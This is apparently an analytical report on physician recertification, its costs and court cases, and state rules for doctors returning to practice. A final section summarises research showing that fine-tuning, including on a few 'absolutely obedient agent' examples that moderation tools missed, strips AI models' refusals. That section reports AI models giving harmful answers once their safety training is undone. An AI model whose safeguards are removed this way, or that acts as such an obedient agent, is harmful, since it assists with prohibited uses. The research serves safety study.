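In February 2015 ABIM's president, Richard Baron, announced that the board "clearly got it wrong" and apologised for launching programmes that weren't ready. ABIM suspended the practice assessment, patient survey and patient safety requirements for at least two years, and never reinstated them. It also changed the website's wording to "participating in MOC", froze enrolment fees until 2017, and promised a more relevant exam and credit for more of the courses that doctors already took. ABIM kept the ten-year exam and the 100-point requirement.

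ABIM had therefore dropped the parts of MOC most closely tied to a doctor's own patients and kept the test of knowledge. The dropped parts also had problems. Kempen warned that a doctor who had to improve average blood sugar readings for a practice module might push some patients' levels dangerously low. He gave no case in which this had happened, but the worry is reasonable whenever a doctor has to improve a measurement by a deadline.

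Teirstein also founded a competitor in 2015, the National Board of Physicians and Surgeons (NBPAS). It requires a valid licence, a past certificate from one of the established boards and about 50 hours of continuing education every two years, but no exam. NBPAS therefore competes only for renewals and relies on the older boards to test doctors the first time. Hudes (2026), in *The American Board of Internal Medicine maintenance of certification lawsuit*, notes that some hospitals and insurers recognise NBPAS and others don't, so a doctor's standing can depend on where the doctor works.

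ABMS responded to the wider discontent by setting up an outside panel, the Continuing Board Certification: Vision for the Future Commission, which reported in February 2019. The commission told the boards to offer an alternative to the single high-stakes exam and to use frequent assessments that help doctors find gaps in their knowledge. It also said that hospitals should not deny doctors privileges solely because of their certification status. ABMS could change how the boards assess doctors because it controls their standards, but it could only urge hospitals to change their bylaws on privileges.

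The boards were already moving away from the long exam. Radiology replaced its ten-year exam with weekly questions in 2019, and ABIM tried a shorter test every two years before launching the LKA. But opposition continued. By August 2023, more than 12,000 people had signed a new petition asking ABIM to pause recertification (*The American Board of Internal Medicine is under fire*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). A few weeks later, the main cardiology societies announced that they would seek a board separate from ABIM. ABMS turned down their application in 2025.

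### What MOC costs, and who bears it

The $5.7 billion estimate for all ABIM's doctors comes from Sandhu, Dudley and Kazi (2015), who simulated the programme as ABIM ran it after the apology. They estimated the fees and hours that each kind of internist would spend on MOC over ten years, valued the hours at doctors' pay, and ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The average was $23,607 per doctor, ranging from $16,725 for a general internist to $40,495 for a specialist in blood diseases and cancer.

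About 90% of this is the doctors' own time. The model has them spending 32.7 million hours on MOC, worth $5.1 billion, while testing costs come to $561 million. Dividing through gives roughly 135 hours per doctor over the decade at $156 an hour, plus $2,300 in fees:

135 × $156 + $2,300 ≈ $23,400

The small difference from the published average is due to rounding. Halving the hours lowers the cost to about $12,800, and doubling them raises it to about $44,400. Nobody had good measurements of the hours, so the 95% interval for the average is wide, from $5,380 to $66,383. The result also depends on how many MOC points doctors earn from courses they would have taken anyway to keep their licences. If most points come from such courses, much of the time is not an extra cost of MOC.

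Peri and Eisenberg cite the $23,000 as part of MOC's "financial burden" without separating time from fees, so a reader could easily mistake all of it for fees. The fees are much lower; Courthouse News reports that ABIM charged $160 a year in 2019, plus a fee for the assessment.

The LKA has probably changed this calculation. A doctor who stays on it for ten years receives 1,200 questions and spends less than two minutes on each, for a total of under 40 hours, or about $6,200 at the same hourly rate. This excludes time spent preparing and reading the explanations afterwards.

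The boards respond to objections about cost by saying that MOC may pay for itself, because Medicare spent slightly less on patients whose doctors had to recertify. Even if that saving is real, it goes to Medicare, not to the doctors who spend hours on MOC. This helps explain why arguing that MOC benefits society has done little to calm physicians.

### What physicians say about relevance and burden

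Cook, Blachman and colleagues (2016), in *Physician Attitudes About Maintenance of Certification*, sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 4,583 American physicians in all specialties, and 988 replied (21.6%). Of those who answered each question:

- 24% agreed that MOC activities were relevant to their patients.
- 15% thought them worth the time and effort.
- 12% found them well integrated into their daily routine.
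- 81% called them a burden.
- 9% believed that patients cared whether they took part.

Doctors were dissatisfied across specialties. Almost four in five of those surveyed did not reply, and annoyed doctors may have been more likely to respond, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. But for a majority of the whole sample to think MOC worthwhile, about 60% of nonrespondents would have to think so, four times the share among respondents, which seems unlikely.

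More than 34,000 physicians answered the Vision Commission's 2018 survey, of whom about 12% valued the programme, 46% had mixed feelings and 41% did not value it. The commission circulated its questionnaire widely instead of drawing a random sample, so even this many responses may not represent physicians as a whole. The 2010 poll of *New England Journal of Medicine* readers that Kempen cites, in which about two thirds opposed MOC for doctors with lifetime certificates, has the same weakness. ABIM's recent survey was far more favourable, with nearly all respondents reporting that they learned something from LKA questions. These results are compatible because a doctor can learn from a question and still resent having to answer it, and because ABIM asked about a newer and less demanding test.

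The complaint about relevance is strongest among doctors with narrow practices. A cardiologist who only implants pacemakers gains little from studying heart infections. Peri and Eisenberg defend MOC by arguing that specialists lose core skills as their work narrows and that MOC makes them keep those skills up. This is a good reason to test core skills if the certificate will continue to cover them, but a weaker reason to make doctors hold the broad certificate to keep a narrow job. The boards have partly conceded the complaint about relevance by letting some doctors choose questions closer to their work. ABPMR, the board for physical medicine and rehabilitation, announced that it would add a question about relevance to all its longitudinal assessments in the second quarter of 2026.

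### The claim that MOC is an illegal tie

Several groups of doctors have sued to end compulsory MOC. Their main argument is that it is illegal tying under the Sherman Act, the central American antitrust law. A seller ties two products when it will sell one only to buyers who also take the other. Many ties are legal, but a tie becomes illegal when a seller uses its power in the market for the first product to force sales of the second, so that competitors in the second market lose customers they might have won on merit. The doctors argued that the initial certificate was the first product and MOC the second, and that the boards had used a monopoly in certificates to capture part of the market for continuing education.

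*Kenney v. American Board of Internal Medicine* began in 2018 as a class action for roughly 100,000 doctors. The trial judge dismissed it the next year, holding that the certificate and MOC were "part of a single product" (quoted in ABIM, 2019). The Third Circuit appeals court agreed in February 2021. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Dismisses Sherman Act And RICO Claims Against Certification Board* (2021) summarises the reasoning. The internists had pointed out that other organisations sold ways of staying current and that ABIM billed separately for MOC. The court held that neither fact showed separate demand for ABIM's MOC. In its view, a doctor who decides to buy the certificate has in effect decided to buy the renewals too.

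In *Siva v. American Board of Radiology* (2022), the Seventh Circuit rejected much of the boards' argument but still ruled for the board. Judge Scudder imagined a board that revoked the certificate of any radiologist who did not subscribe to its office supplies, and called the subscription "maintenance of certification". That name would not make the supplies and the certificate one product. For the same reason, the court would not accept that MOC was part of the certificate merely because the board had included it.

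Siva still had to show that MOC competed with the continuing education that radiologists buy elsewhere, but failed to do so. The programme required credits but told radiologists to get them from other providers, and its weekly questions earned no credits. Siva also damaged the case by calling MOC "worthless", because if no radiologist would freely choose MOC over a course, forcing radiologists to buy it takes no sales from course providers. The court added that a board with a lawful monopoly may charge a monopoly price, may spread it over several years, and may make doctors "jump through some hoops as well".

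Two psychiatrists then rewrote their complaint to add what Siva's had lacked. They alleged that New Hampshire and Washington accept MOC in place of the 50 education credits a year that a licence otherwise requires. MOC requires only 30, so course providers would sell 20 fewer credits a year to each doctor who took that route. One plaintiff had also received 60 credits for passing the recertification exam and used them towards state licences. The Seventh Circuit ruled against them two to one in *Emily Lazarou v. American Board of Psychiatry and Neurology* (2025). The majority found it implausible that anyone would pay a $175 annual fee, complete an improvement project and take either a day-long exam or 30 short ones to avoid buying a few credits.

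Judge Maldonado dissented. The psychiatrists had alleged that some grandfathered colleagues, whose certificates don't depend on MOC, buy it instead of other courses. The court had treated that fact as missing in *Siva*, and Maldonado accused the majority of changing its requirements. The dissent's argument is stronger here, because the majority was guessing at what doctors would buy before either side had been able to gather evidence. The case may still have been weak, since a few voluntary buyers do not make much of a market.

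The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons separately alleged that ABMS had conspired with 80% of American hospitals, and with insurers, to make certification compulsory. That claim also failed. According to Shearman & Sterling's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Section 1 Complaint Against Medical Board*, the association had not pleaded the elements of such a conspiracy. The judges in all these cases ruled on the complaints alone, so none decided whether MOC improves care or is worth its cost.

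#### Where the litigation stood in late 2026

Two later cases involve ABIM but do not challenge MOC directly. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) shows that the first, which the same association brought, concerned threats to revoke doctors' certificates over what they said about Covid and abortion. Hudes instead describes the suit as an attack on the tie between certification and MOC. The judge dismissed the claims against the boards, partly because a private board is not an arm of the state. Justia's *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons* (2025) records an appeal that October.

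The second case could matter more. Osteopathic physicians have their own medical degree and boards, but since 2015 they have trained in the same residency programmes as other doctors. ABIM lets trainees sit its initial certification exam only if an ABIM-certified programme director vouches for them, according to Medical Economics (2025). Two osteopathic organisations and several doctors sued, arguing that this rule shuts out directors with osteopathic certificates.

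ABIM responded that the law against monopolisation does not apply when a professional body sets standards. The U.S. Department of Justice told the court in its *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2026) that no such exemption exists. In July 2026 the judge dismissed the tying, boycott and restraint-of-trade claims but let the plaintiffs redraft them, and allowed the monopolisation claim to proceed. ACOI's *ABIM Lawsuit* (2026), a plaintiff's account, describes the ruling as an early procedural step. The two sides can now gather evidence. A win for the osteopaths would give MOC's opponents a legal route that doesn't depend on proving tying, but it would not abolish MOC.

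### What the state laws do

Opponents of MOC have won more from legislatures than from the courts. The first fight was over maintenance of licensure, a system that the Federation of State Medical Boards wanted and whose requirements doctors could meet through MOC. The Federation picked Ohio as a pilot state, but 15 Ohio medical organisations joined to defeat the plan in 2012, according to Kempen, who opposed it. Had the system spread, doctors who gave up MOC might have had to meet the state's requirements another way to keep practising.

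Oklahoma passed the first law against compulsory MOC in 2016, and more than a dozen states have since passed similar laws. The weaker laws forbid the state from requiring MOC for a licence, although no state was doing so. The stronger ones also limit hospitals and insurers. Texas, for example, generally bars hospitals and health plans from treating doctors differently because of MOC, but a hospital may do so if its medical staff vote for it or if an accreditor requires it.

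None of these laws changes ABIM's requirements. A Texas internist who stops MOC may be able to keep a hospital job but will lose the certificate, and may need it after moving to another state. Other rules encourage certification. The Texas court noted that forty states have joined a compact that speeds up licensing for board-certified doctors.

ABMS objects that such laws interfere with a hospital's right to choose its own standards. The objection has some force, because a hospital may have good reasons to want recertified surgeons. When Maryland considered such a bill in 2018, it asked the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers for their view, and they encouraged the state to make room for competing certifiers. A hospital could then still ask for proof of current knowledge, without one organisation deciding what counts as proof.

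### Exempt doctors and a paid examiner

The exemption for grandfathered doctors is the hardest part of MOC to defend. The boards justify retesting by the years since training, yet they exempt the doctors who trained longest ago. A doctor whom ABIM certified in 1989 at age 30 is now about 67. Few exempt doctors volunteer for MOC. A study that Siva cited found that only 14% of grandfathered radiologists did. Kempen added that the chief executives of ABMS and the Federation of State Medical Boards had each certified once and never renewed.

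The boards reply that they promised these doctors a certificate for life, and that breaking the promise would be unfair and might invite lawsuits. That explains the exemption but doesn't show that it is safe. The comparisons of exempt and non-exempt internists did not find worse care among the exempt, which is somewhat reassuring for their patients but weakens the boards' case for requiring other doctors to maintain certification. The exempt doctors will retire before any rule ends the exemption.

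Critics also distrust the boards because they depend on fees from the physicians they examine. Drolet and Tandon (2017), in *Fees for Certification and Finances of Medical Specialty Boards*, found that the boards took in $263 million in 2013, mostly from exam fees, and spent $239 million. As the critics say, a board funded this way gains from adding requirements, but it also has a reason to keep the test easy so that physicians keep paying. Siva alleged both problems in the complaint, calling the radiologists' exams onerous and the weekly questions very easy.

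Someone has to pay for testing, and the alternatives to fees have drawbacks. Hospitals would have an interest in passing the doctors they already employ, and government funding would bring political control, which many doctors oppose even more. ABMS also says that the boards adopted MOC partly because the public wanted better care, whereas Kempen says ABMS imposed it on several reluctant boards. Both accounts could be true, and neither shows whether fees distort the standard. MOC has no outside body that sets the pass mark and the frequency of testing without receiving any fees. Such a body would address the conflict of interest more directly.

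### Faults in the design of MOC

ABIM applied the 2014 requirements to all its internists with time-limited certificates at the same time, with no comparison group and no results from a trial run. It withdrew the requirements a year later because doctors were angry, and it never found out whether having doctors measure their own practice had helped patients.

The boards decide how much work MOC involves, but about nine tenths of its estimated cost is doctors' time, which doesn't appear in the boards' accounts. The boards also leave others to decide the consequences for doctors who aren't certified. ABIM can truthfully say that certification is voluntary and that hospitals and insurers make their own decisions, while a hospital can say that it merely follows the board. As a result, neither takes responsibility when a doctor loses a job over certification.

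A lapsed certificate also does not show why it lapsed. Emily Lazarou, one of the two psychiatrists, alleged that she could not finish her recertification exam because the board had refused her an accommodation as a nursing mother. Her certificate lapsed just as it would have if she had failed the exam, although nobody had found anything wrong with her treatment of patients. By her account, she could then no longer practise psychiatry by video in four states where she still held a licence.

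## Physicians returning after an absence: board rules and assessment results

A specialty board sets the same requirements for every doctor whose certificate is due for renewal, but when a physician wants to see patients again after years away, the state medical board looks at that physician's history and plans and decides what must happen first. State boards have very little research to guide these decisions.

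### The Federation's 2025 policy

The main national guidance is the Federation of State Medical Boards' *Reentry to Practice* (2025), which the Federation's delegates adopted that April. It covers doctors who return to the field they trained in after a long period without patient care, including those who stayed home with children, moved into management, or retired and changed their minds. Much of it also applies to physician assistants. The Federation has merged its separate policy for doctors who left because of illness into this guidance. A board must still establish that these doctors are well enough to work, but after that they should face the same requirements as other returning doctors.

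The Federation recommends a re-entry process after more than two years away. It bases that figure on the experience of state boards and assessment experts, not on any study showing that doctors become unsafe at that point, and tells boards to apply it flexibly. Consulting on patients or supervising their care, in person or by video, counts as active practice, so a doctor who has only supervised others for three years has not been absent.

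Boards should decide each case on its own facts. The Federation suggests that they consider how long the doctor practised before leaving, how long ago training ended, any disciplinary record and whether the doctor took part in continuing certification. They should also ask whether illness contributed to the absence and what the doctor did while away, since teaching, reviewing charts, taking courses and volunteering may all help. Another factor is the work the doctor plans to do, especially whether it matches the old job and involves procedures. The Federation does not weight these factors, so two boards could reach quite different decisions about the same doctor.

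A board may require anything from proof of recent courses to a formal programme with clinical training. Between these, it may ask for a mentor or a supervisor. A mentor gives advice and support but has no special duty to report to the board. A supervisor watches the doctor work and tells the board whether the doctor can practise independently. Ideally, supervisors work in the same clinical area, are board certified, and have five years of continuous practice and no disciplinary history. The Federation also wants boards to check supervisors for bias and, in some cases, reject them for it.

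### How the states differ

The Association of American Medical Colleges reported during the Covid-19 pandemic that 49 state boards had re-entry policies, with thresholds ranging from one to ten years of absence. Even states with the same threshold treat returning doctors differently.

Oregon requires a re-entry plan for doctors who have been away from practice for more than 24 months. According to the Oregon Medical Board's *Re-Entry to Clinical Practice* (2011), the plan must include an assessment, extra training or mentorship. It ends when the programme or mentor confirms in writing that the doctor is fit to return. The board and the doctor sign a non-disciplinary agreement.

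Under the Alabama Administrative Code's *Reentry To Practice Rule*, more than two years away from practice creates a "rebuttable presumption of clinical incompetence", so the board can assume that a doctor is not competent until the doctor shows otherwise. The rule provides for two general exams, the SPEX and its osteopathic counterpart, the COMVEX. A doctor who fails three times must complete a year of residency or an approved fellowship before trying again. Doctors with an approved plan receive a restricted certificate and must petition the board to lift the restrictions when they finish the plan.

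In Massachusetts, a doctor who has been away for 24 months can avoid a re-entry plan by showing current competence. The Massachusetts Board of Registration in Medicine's *Physician Reentry Program* (2024) lists several ways to show it, including 100 extra hours of relevant courses, passing the SPEX, or certification or recertification by a specialty board within the past two years. None of these guarantees approval, but a doctor who has seen no patients for four years may be able to offer a knowledge test as evidence of readiness to practice.

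The Maine Board of Licensure in Medicine's *Guidelines for Physicians and Physician Assistants Regarding Reentry to Practice*, last revised in 2017, require a re-entry plan after two years out of practice. A doctor whose licence lapsed more than five years ago must apply for a new one, and the board requires a formal programme if the doctor has also been out of practice for more than five years. The Washington Medical Commission's *Reentry to Practice*, adopted in November 2025, encourages but does not require a programme after 24 months, and suggests that doctors consider an informal one after 12.

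States also disagree about what the public and future employers should learn. Maine and Massachusetts describe re-entry agreements as a way to keep patients safe, not as punishment. But Maine's sample agreement is a public record that the board reports to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database of actions against health workers, while Massachusetts does not report its agreements to the database. A doctor who took time off to raise children could reasonably object to being listed alongside doctors who harmed patients.

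North Carolina draws the most doubtful distinction, between doctors who kept their licence active while away and those who did not. Under the flow chart in the North Carolina Medical Board's *NCMB MD/DO Reentry Process*, doctors who have been away for over two years and have no active North Carolina licence go through a board review, which can lead to anything from a set of courses to a full competency assessment. Those who kept the licence active assess themselves and monitor their own return. But doctors can keep a licence active without practising, by paying the renewal fee and taking the required courses. In *A national survey of 'inactive' physicians in the United States of America*, which covered doctors under 65, 80% of the inactive ones had kept at least one licence, so a rule that applies mainly to lapsed licences will miss many long absences.

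Boards can find out about long absences by asking licensees whether they are seeing patients. When the Federation surveyed boards for its 2025 policy, 57% of those that replied asked this question. The Federation now recommends that all boards ask it at every renewal.

Practice abroad varies just as much. The General Medical Council's *Skills fade literature review* found that Ireland and France required nothing of doctors returning from a break, while Australia and New Zealand had legal requirements, particularly after three years away. In Britain, the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges wrote checklists for doctors returning after only three months. Its working group chose three months by consensus, much as the American boards settled on two years.

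### Why changing specialty is not re-entry

The Federation treats a return to a different specialty as retraining. An obstetrician-gynaecologist who wants to become a family doctor would probably need a new residency. One who wants to stop delivering babies and practise only gynaecology might not need to retrain, because the original training covered gynaecology.

Massachusetts excludes doctors who are changing specialty from its re-entry programme and directs them to a mini-residency, a fellowship or formal retraining. Oregon also says its programme is not a way to switch specialties. *Pediatricians Over 50 Reentering Clinical Practice* cites a study of 604 Arizona physicians who returned to practice, 62 of whom had changed the focus of their specialty.

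The rule makes sense, because a good record in obstetrics is little evidence of how well someone treats an old man with heart failure. But a licence covers all of medicine, so the board notices a change of field only if an absence has already brought the doctor to its attention. Otherwise, it is up to employers, insurers and hospital privileging committees to object. A hospital that reviewed an AI system only when the supplier shipped a new version would have the same problem, because staff could start using the old version for a new task without anything prompting a check of how well it performed.

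### One internist's return

Suppose a general internist in Maine stops work to look after a parent and lets the licence lapse. Four years later, a clinic offers the internist a job. Maine does not automatically require a formal programme for absences shorter than five years, but the internist must still draw up a plan with an assessment, refresher education, supervised practice and a final assessment.

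A board-approved assessor looks for gaps in the internist's knowledge and skills. The board might ask for the SPEX. Under Maine's sample agreement, the internist would need a score of at least 75 and could try three times within a year. If the internist passed but knew little about the newer diabetes drugs and had trouble with the clinic's electronic records, the plan would include courses on diabetes and practice with the records system, and perhaps a mini-residency if the gaps were wider. The internist pays for all of this.

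The board then issues a conditional licence, which restricts the internist to working at a named clinic under a named supervisor. For at least the first 240 hours of patient care, about six weeks of full-time work, the supervisor takes part in each patient's treatment closely enough to be personally responsible for it. This stage ends only when the internist has completed the hours and the supervisor has concluded that patients no longer need such close oversight.

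For at least the next 12 months, the internist sees patients under general supervision. The supervisor regularly reviews a representative sample of cases and discusses them with the internist. The board receives a monthly report, and a separate one within 48 hours if the internist's care seriously endangers a patient. The board can extend this stage if the reports show signs of a weakness, and it can make the internist surrender the licence if it decides the return is unlikely to succeed. The internist must stop practising at once if the supervisor leaves. When the board is satisfied that the internist has completed the agreement, it issues a full licence.

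The same internist might finish sooner in Massachusetts, where plans last one to twelve months. The doctor first shadows the supervisor with no responsibility for patients, then treats some under direct supervision. In the last stage, the doctor examines patients alone but must discuss each patient's findings, diagnosis and treatment plan. The supervisor can propose shortening or lengthening any stage, but the board must agree.

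### What the assessments found

The best-known study of returning doctors comes from the Center for Personalized Education for Physicians (CPEP), a non-profit that assesses doctors and arranges further education for them. *Physicians Reentering Clinical Practice* (Grace, Korinek and colleagues, 2011) describes the 62 doctors whom CPEP had assessed for re-entry since 2003. All had left voluntarily, were not under discipline and planned to return to their old field. Their average age was about 54, and they had been away for between 1.5 and 23 years, with an average of 8.1. They had left mainly because of family, health, retirement or administrative jobs. Most (79%) came to CPEP because of a licensing board's requirements.

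Each doctor had two or three 90-minute interviews with specialists in the same field. Most also saw three simulated patients (psychiatrists saw two), and all completed a record-keeping exercise and a screening test for cognitive problems. Doctors in some specialties also took a written test. Two physicians from CPEP and its executive director then agreed on a rating.

| Rating | What it meant | Doctors | Share |
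|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ready for independent practice | 15 | 24.2% |
| 2 | Moderate educational needs | 22 | 35.5% |
| 3 | More extensive needs; should start under supervision | 21 | 33.9% |
| 4 | Deficits broad enough to need a residency | 4 | 6.5% |

About three quarters of the doctors therefore needed some education, but very few had to start again. Doctors who had been away longer did worse (P = 0.04), as did older doctors (P = 0.04). The two factors were so closely related that Grace and colleagues did not try to separate them. Doctors who arrived with an active licence did no better than those without one. The sample is too small to rule out a difference, but the result does not support North Carolina's lighter treatment of doctors who kept their licences.

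The link between longer absence and worse performance could also come partly from the assessment itself. At one board's request, CPEP began giving a third interview to doctors who had been away for more than ten years. Ten of the 15 doctors in that group had one, compared with four of the other 47. The third interview gave a specialist another hour and a half to ask questions and find gaps.

We also can't tell how much of the doctors' need for education came from being away. CPEP did not assess them before they left or interview a comparison group of practising doctors in the same way. Some of the 47 who needed education might have needed it anyway, since older doctors who never stop working also tend to score lower on tests of knowledge. The 62 also don't represent returning doctors in general. In the national survey, doctors who had gone back to work had been away for an average of 4.3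 years, roughly half as long as the CPEP group. Boards may have sent CPEP the cases that worried them most, and doctors who found the process too expensive or too daunting would not have been assessed at all.

Grace and colleagues concluded that their data "justify mandates" for objective testing before doctors return. The data support testing some doctors after long absences, but they don't show whether a board should require it after two years away or five, or whether testing makes patients safer. CPEP sells the kind of assessment that such mandates would require.

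About a quarter of the doctors had an active licence when they enrolled, and by May 2010 about two thirds did. Twenty-two had enrolled in CPEP's education programme, of whom 16 had finished, three were still enrolled and three had withdrawn. All 16 who finished were practising, but this is unsurprising because the education takes place while the doctor is returning to practice, so finishing it more or less requires having a job. The follow-up did not check how the doctors' patients fared.

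Other programmes report similar successes with even fewer participants. Guth, Luber and colleagues (2020), in *Physician reentry*, reviewed the published results and found that none had a comparison group. At the University of New Mexico, 11 of 12 participants over ten years obtained unrestricted licences. At Oregon Health Sciences University, 14 doctors successfully took part in paid, supervised practice.

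*Success and Challenge When Returning to Clinical Practice* (Green, Iqbal and colleagues, 2019) describes 12 doctors who completed Drexel University's course for anaesthesiologists between 2012 and 2018. In the first week, Drexel assessed them with multiple-choice exams, discussions of clinical cases and three simulated patients, then designed each doctor's course around their gaps and plans. Nine of the 12 achieved their goal, usually a job or a place in a residency. They only observed in the operating theatre and practised on mannequins and actors instead. Many had no licence and so could not get malpractice insurance, and Drexel had found that arranging both would make the course too slow and too expensive to run. Drexel's final letter describes each doctor's accomplishments but explicitly does not endorse their competence to practise, so the doctor's next employer has to judge that.

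Because states set different thresholds, researchers could run better studies by comparing doctors who returned after similar absences in a strict state and a lenient one. They could also compare doctors who returned just before and just after the two-year mark, or follow those who returned during an emergency, when boards may waive the usual rules. According to Guth and colleagues, 37% of the returning doctors in a 2011 national survey had any additional training before going back. The other 63% could serve as a comparison group, though a far from perfect one.

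The boards would first have to keep records. In the Federation's survey, 69% of the boards that replied collected no data on how many people left practice and applied to return. The Federation now recommends that boards track how many doctors complete re-entry, how long they stay in practice, and what complaints and discipline follow. Researchers would need to pool results across states, because the numbers in each are small. For example, the Oregon Medical Board's *Re-Entry to Practice* counts 66 physicians who returned through agreements with the board in the five years to December 2024.

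### How quickly knowledge and skills fade

Wider research on memory and skill gives some idea of when a review should begin. The General Medical Council's *Skills fade* (2014) gathered evidence on doctors, other health workers, soldiers and people in technical jobs. It found that skills decline over 6 to 18 months, steeply at first and then more slowly, but it found no agreed point at which a returning doctor should be tested. Many studies followed people for up to two years because research projects have to end, not because anything particular happens then.

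One often-quoted figure in that review comes from a 1998 analysis by Arthur and colleagues. After 365 days without practice, the average participant's performance had fallen by 0.92 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who started in the middle would drop to about the 18th percentile of the original scores. But *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger analysis of 457 reports, points out that earlier reviews relied on a modest number of studies, most of which tested people after short intervals. Few of the people in the research that the GMC gathered were experts with years of practice, and most studies measured one skill at a time. An internist's ability to diagnose the cause of a patient's weight loss may not fade in the same way as a soldier's ability to operate a missile launcher.

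Knowledge and practical skill do not always decline together. In a study of 330 Israeli soldiers included in the GMC's review, proficiency dropped in the first six months after service and then hardly changed up to 18 months. Refreshers improved what the soldiers remembered but not how well they performed the task. If doctors are similar, 100 hours of courses could restore a returning surgeon's knowledge but not their surgical skill.

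How quickly doctors lose a practical skill depends heavily on the procedure, and also on their experience. Main and Anderson (2023), in *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, found that skill at managing an emergency airway or using a defibrillator declines four to six months after training. Keyhole surgery skills decline after six to eight months, whereas skill at inserting catheters for dialysis lasts at least a year. Experienced surgeons still had most of their keyhole skills 18 months after a course, but novices had returned to their starting level by then.

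Using a skill seems to preserve it. Practising doctors who took a course in bedside ultrasound raised their median score on a knowledge test from 60% to 90%, and eight months later it was still 87%. Their practical scores rose from 36 to 72 points and then fell by only two to seven. These doctors had returned to wards where they could use what they had learned, which an absent doctor can't do.

Only one study in Main and Anderson's review looked specifically at skills after time away from practice. It relied on self-reports from British eye surgeons who had stopped doing cataract operations for eight months during the pandemic. After they resumed, 29% reported difficulties in the operating theatre, and less experienced surgeons reported them more often. Only one in nine had a formal plan for returning.

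These results give little support to the two-year threshold. It looks late for a surgeon or an anaesthesiologist, because much of the measurable loss happens in the first year, and it may be too early for a psychiatrist who kept up with the journals. Main and Anderson think returning practitioners should be able to begin with simpler work and take on complex work after an assessment on the job. That would fit the evidence better than any single number of months. Washington's informal programme after 12 months and the Massachusetts option of a licence that excludes some or all surgery are small steps towards this.

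### Do the rules keep safe doctors out?

Many doctors complain that re-entry costs too much and that there are too few places. The Federation agrees that programmes are costly but thinks this is unavoidable, because assessing and supporting one doctor takes a lot of other people's time. Guth and colleagues found only six American programmes with working websites in 2020, and none was designed for emergency physicians. Drexel takes one anaesthesiologist at a time. MDedge describes an obstetrician who moved from Rhode Island to Texas to refresh her surgical skills after four years caring for relatives.

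Some of the obstacles are circular and could be fixed without lowering the standard. A doctor may need supervised work with patients to regain a licence, but needs a licence to do that work. In many states doctors can't buy malpractice insurance without a licence, and hospitals grant privileges only to doctors who have both. Some states solve this with a temporary or training licence, but others don't offer one. The Federation has asked boards to check whether any such licence they offer would work for returning doctors.

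It's much harder to say how many doctors the rules keep out. The American Medical Association's *Support for physician return to clinical practice* gives the usual estimate that about 10,000 physicians qualify to re-enter practice each year. Grace and colleagues show where a figure of that size comes from. In Arizona, 4.6% of the physicians who renewed their licences between 2003 and 2006 had returned to practice during those three years, or about 1.5% a year. Applied to the 661,400 physicians then working in the United States, that gives:

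0.015 × 661,400 ≈ 9,900

A figure that people still use in 2025 matches an extrapolation from one state about twenty years ago. It estimates how many doctors return and leaves out those who want to but can't. In the national survey, fewer than a quarter of inactive physicians had firm plans to go back. The director of Drexel's programme told an interviewer that demand had been steady for several years and that no data showed a rush to return (Drexel University, 2014).

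Oregon's count suggests that many returning doctors never go through a formal process. The state has a little over 1% of the American population, so its share of the estimated 10,000 doctors who return each year nationally would be more than 100, but only about 13 a year return through the board's agreements. Many of the others may have been away for less than two years, or the national estimate may be too high.

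Employers and Medicare can also delay a physician's return. In *Physician reentry*, Mitchell (2025) interviewed Ryan Mullins, a family doctor who went back to seeing patients in New Mexico after more than 11 years, most of them in executive jobs. He had considered working half a day a week in a clinic to maintain his skills, but malpractice insurance would have cost more than he would have earned there. He lost one job because a hospital wanted references from people who had worked with him in family medicine within the past five years. His licence took four months, and Medicare took another three and a half to approve him. Nearly all his trouble came from paperwork and insurance, and no one in the interview doubts that he was a good doctor.

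The complaint is therefore stronger against the cost and delay of the process than against assessing doctors at all, because most of the doctors CPEP assessed did have gaps. The 15 who were ready to work straight away had the best reason to feel aggrieved, but the board could not have known beforehand that they were ready, and doctors are poor judges of their own gaps.

A fairer system would give every returning doctor a short, inexpensive assessment and save the long programmes for those who need them. It would also spread the cost. Washington's commission suggests that employers could pay in exchange for a period of service, and the AMA supports legislation to help with doctors' direct costs. Supervisors would still be hard to find. The North Carolina Medical Board used to help design and oversee re-entry programmes, but it stopped after deciding that returning doctors needed more attention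 and expertise than it could provide.

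## What happens to a model's behaviour when it is changed: experiments and deployed updates

Assessors of returning doctors know roughly what to look for, because time away from practice leaves knowledge out of date and weakens practical skills but is unlikely to make a doctor dishonest. Nobody can assume that the effects of modifying an AI model will be similarly limited. In several experiments, training on one narrow task changed a model's behaviour on subjects that the training data never mentioned. Companies have also released updates with faults that their own tests missed. Other changes have made models safer, so a modified model can deserve more or less trust than its predecessor.

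### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

AI companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with fraud. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether models still refuse such requests after fine-tuning. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small model whose parameters Meta had published. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5 before and after one pass through public training sets meant to be harmless.

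| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2, LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues kept the standing instructions the same before and after training on each dataset, so the training must have caused the change. They suggest that changing the model's parameters may undo its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may make it less likely to refuse. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Adding safety examples to the Alpaca data helped only partly. With 500 of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%.

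Deliberate attacks did far more damage. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Fine-tuning on ten other examples had almost the same effect, though they contained nothing harmful and only taught the model that it was an "absolutely obedient agent". None of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged these examples.

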